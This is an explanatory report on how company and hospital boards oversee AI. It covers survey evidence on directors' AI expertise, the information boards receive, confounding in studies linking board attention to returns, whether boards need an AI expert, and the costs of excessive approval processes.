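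AI expertise looks rarer in larger groups of companies. ISS, which advises shareholders on how to vote, found that 481 of 3,048 American companies (16%) disclosed a director with AI skills. PR Newswire's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026) counts directors rather than companies and gives a figure of 2.7%. If each board had eleven members and these experts were spread at random, about 26% of boards would have at least one (1 − 0.973¹¹).

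People also repeat figures without their dates or origins. Axios' *AI gaps in the boardroom are becoming a reputational risk* presents the 39% from 2024 as current. It also credits McKinsey with a survey in which 66% of directors said their boards knew little about AI, but McKinsey was citing somebody else's survey, and the number and wording match Deloitte's. A trustee who read all three could think three organisations had independently found the same thing.

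### Information that directors can use

Directors who understand AI can still oversee it badly if they get poor reports. In PwC's *Governing what's next* (2026), a summary of the September survey, 82% of directors saw ways to improve their board papers. In *Boards put AI investments at risk due to lack of knowledge*, Hodge (2026) reports on PwC's findings and warns that companies could waste their spending on AI, partly because directors have a low opinion of the information behind the strategy.

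Reports on how AI is performing seem to be much rarer than discussions of it. McKinsey says only about 15% of boards receive AI-related metrics. According to EconoTimes, NACD's December figures show that 24% receive reports on the financial effect of AI investments. On either figure, most boards that discuss AI do so without numbers on whether it works. The hospital's trustees also could not learn from a financial report how many sepsis cases the model had missed.

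Some bad news may never reach the board. Nearly a third of the executives in PwC's survey said management could be more open about key risks. Among the 96 from health industries, 41% said that avoiding uncomfortable conversations made their board's decisions worse, compared with 29% of all executives. That group is so small that the 41% could easily be ten points too high or too low. Still, the finding is a reason for trustees to ask directly what has gone wrong.

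Setting up a committee does not by itself make a company ready to deploy AI. In a survey by Sedgwick, a company that manages insurance claims, 70% of Fortune 500 executives said their companies had AI risk committees, but only 14% said they were fully ready to deploy AI (Fortune, 2025).

McKinsey gives a better example from a regional health system. Each quarter, the chief executive shows the board a single map of all AI pilots, including tools for scheduling and transcription. The board uses it to ask whether successful pilots are growing and weak ones are losing funding quickly enough. The map is useful because it leads to a decision. For the note tool, the imaginary hospital could add the minutes saved per doctor, the share of notes doctors corrected, and the number of false allergies found in a sample, each beside the figure management forecast before launch.

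Jørgensen (2026), in *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance*, hopes that AI will make directors less dependent on management by helping them analyse and question what they are told. In PwC's survey, 99% of executives thought boards should use AI in their oversight, while 35% of directors in a 2025 survey said their boards did. An AI tool could detect that the sepsis pilot covered two wards in March's papers and four in June's. It could not find a fault that management had left out of both sets of papers unless the trustees also gave it access to incident reports or other records.

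### Evidence on results

The most quoted evidence that directors' knowledge improves financial results comes from a 2025 MIT study. According to McKinsey, organisations with "digitally and AI-savvy" boards had a return on equity (profit divided by the value of shareholders' stake) 10.9 percentage points higher than their peers, while those without such boards were 3.8 percent below their industry's average.

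The gap is large enough to deserve attention, but the directors may not have caused it. Profitable companies may find it easier to recruit sought-after directors. A very good chief executive could both raise profits and invite experts onto the board. Return on equity can also rise without the business improving. Suppose a company makes $10 million on equity of $100 million, a return of 10%. If it borrows $50 million to buy back shares and pays $3 million a year in interest, it makes $7 million on equity of $50 million, a return of 14%.

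Protiviti's survey has a similar problem. Boards discussed AI at every meeting in 63% of the organisations that reported high returns from it, compared with 13% of those that reported low returns. Protiviti's press release, *Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting* (2026), says that boards with AI as a standing item are "significantly more likely to achieve strong returns". But nobody measured the returns, and the same person described both the board's habits and the success of the company's AI. Someone enthusiastic about AI may exaggerate both.

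The 63% is the share of organisations with high returns whose boards discussed AI at every meeting, not the chance that such a board had high returns. Only 18% of all respondents reported high returns, while 27% reported moderate ones and 55% low ones. Combining those shares with how often each group's boards discussed AI shows that fewer than half of the boards that discussed it at every meeting, about 43%, were in organisations reporting high returns. That is still far more than the 9% or so among all other boards. About 27% of the boards that discussed AI at every meeting were in organisations reporting low returns.

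Industry could explain part of the gap. In Protiviti's survey, 55% of boards in technology, media and telecommunications discussed AI at every meeting, about twice the overall share, and these companies may also find it easier to profit from AI. In this invented example, 50 of 100 technology companies succeed with AI, compared with 10 of 100 other companies, and board attention makes no difference in either group.

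| | Boards that discuss AI at every meeting | Successes | Other boards | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology companies | 80 | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| Other companies | 20 | 2 | 80 | 8 |
| All | 100 | 42 (42%) | 100 | 18 (18%) |

Companies whose boards pay attention to AI appear more than twice as successful as others, but only because most of them are technology companies. Comparing companies within the same industry would remove this error, but success could still have come before the board's attention. When a company's AI is making money, its managers have good news to report and will gladly put AI on the board's agenda.

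Research on hospital boards is closer to the trustees' concerns because it covers the quality of care. Jha and Epstein surveyed the chairs of American hospital boards for *Hospital Governance and the Quality of Care* (2010). Fewer than half said that quality was one of their board's top two priorities, and boards of high-performing hospitals did much more about quality than boards of low-performing ones. Tsai, Jha and colleagues studied hospitals in the United States and England for *Hospital Board and Management Practices Are Strongly Related to Hospital Performance on Clinical Quality Metrics* (2015). Managers monitored clinical quality better where boards paid more attention to it, and better-managed hospitals provided better care.

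The second study suggests that a board might help patients by asking about quality, which leads managers to measure it and staff to fix the problems they find. The same process is plausible for AI, though neither study was about AI. Both studies also compared different hospitals instead of following the same hospitals as their boards changed, so the results might reflect well-run hospitals attracting conscientious trustees.

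Executives' opinions are not enough to establish whether their board is effective. In PwC's survey, 95% of executives who sat on the board rated it excellent or good, compared with 17% of those who rarely dealt with it. Those on the board may know more about its work, but they are also rating themselves.

An experiment would provide better evidence. A group that runs twenty hospitals could introduce quarterly reviews of AI by a board committee at ten randomly chosen hospitals, and at the other ten a year later. It could then compare how long faults went unfixed and how many systems delivered the benefit management had forecast. The same outside team would have to look for faults at all twenty, because hospitals with more oversight would otherwise find more faults and look worse. With only twenty hospitals, the experiment could detect only a large effect, but it would still be more informative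 than another survey of opinions.

### Whether the board needs an AI expert

Few boards have recruited an AI specialist. In Deloitte's survey, 10% of respondents said their boards were adding specialists as new directors, while 36% said their boards regularly brought in outside specialists. In PwC's 2026 survey, 81% of directors rated a candidate's fit with the board's culture as very important, but only 27% said the same of specialised expertise such as AI.

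The main argument for having an expert on the board is that other directors may not know which questions to ask. Before the hospital bought its first model, a trustee who had tested clinical software might have asked how Epic defined sepsis, and the answer would have cast doubt on the advertised accuracy. Outside advisers usually answer the questions directors ask them, and management often chooses the advisers. McKinsey argues that a company building its strategy around AI needs several directors with experience in AI and product development so they can challenge management credibly.

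Gesser and colleagues are more doubtful about adding an AI expert to the board. Few people have both deep AI expertise and the other qualities of a good director, and in their view very few companies depend on AI enough to need such a person. Other directors may defer to the expert too much and stop learning about AI themselves. Experts may also have conflicts of interest, because they own shares in AI companies or do business with suppliers. A board that adds an AI expert may have to explain why it has none for cybersecurity or political risk. They add that these problems should not deter a company that finds a candidate with relevant experience who would also make a good director.

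Deference is probably the most serious of these problems, because one mistaken expert could mislead the whole board. Sandlin and colleagues warn boards not to rely on a single director or committee, and want all directors to have a basic knowledge of AI. MSCI Institute's *Enhancing AI Governance* judges directors by their independence, motivation, available time and power to act, as well as their expertise. An AI professor who sits on five boards but not on the committee that reviews AI would do badly on these criteria despite their expertise.

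The case for an expert is therefore strong for a company that sells AI and much weaker for a hospital that buys it. The hospital's trustees may legally rely on suitable experts, and they could hire a clinical data scientist for a few days a year to examine the highest-rated systems. The adviser should report to the quality committee, not to the executive who wants the system, and should be free to raise questions unprompted. If the trustees do recruit an expert to the board, the chair could ask the other members for their views first, so that they are less likely to simply agree with the expert.

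### The costs of too much oversight

Approval takes time even when directors have no objections. If a board meets every three months and systems become ready at random times, each system waits six or seven weeks on average for the next meeting. A system that needs separate approval for testing, a pilot and full use would wait about four and a half months in total. The trustees could avoid much of this delay by approving the plan once, with limits on the pilot, and letting the committee's chair confirm between meetings that the results were within those limits.

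Requiring too many approvals can also make review a formality. Suppose the quality committee has 90 minutes for AI each quarter. It can spend about eight minutes on each system if it reviews eleven, but less than three if it reviews 35, which is barely enough to read each summary aloud. Approval may then do harm, because doctors who hear that the board has approved a system may check its output less carefully.

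A committee that approves every proposal may still influence results, because management may withdraw weak proposals before the meeting. Rather than count rejections, the trustees could record whether their questions change anything, such as the size of a pilot or the tests that management runs. But they should be careful about abolishing a review that has found nothing. After 20 reviews without a problem, the chance of finding one in the next could still plausibly be as high as 14%. It would make sense to drop the review for a meeting-room scheduler but keep it for a system whose mistakes can kill people.

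Strict rules may also lead staff to use AI secretly. Niemann cites a survey of full-time American employees in which 78% used AI tools at the office and 58% admitted giving sensitive company information to language models. Those figures don't show how many of the tools were unapproved, or whether strict rules led people to hide their use. But if approval for a note tool takes six months and opening a personal chatbot account takes a minute, some doctors will open the account, and the hospital will lose the chance to test what they use.

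The hospital could reduce that temptation by offering an approved chatbot for ordinary work, answering requests for new tools within two weeks, and letting staff report the tools they already use without being punished for it. Sandlin and colleagues suggest that boards track the number of unapproved tools that audits find. The trustees should expect that number to rise at first, because staff who no longer fear punishment will report tools they had been hiding.
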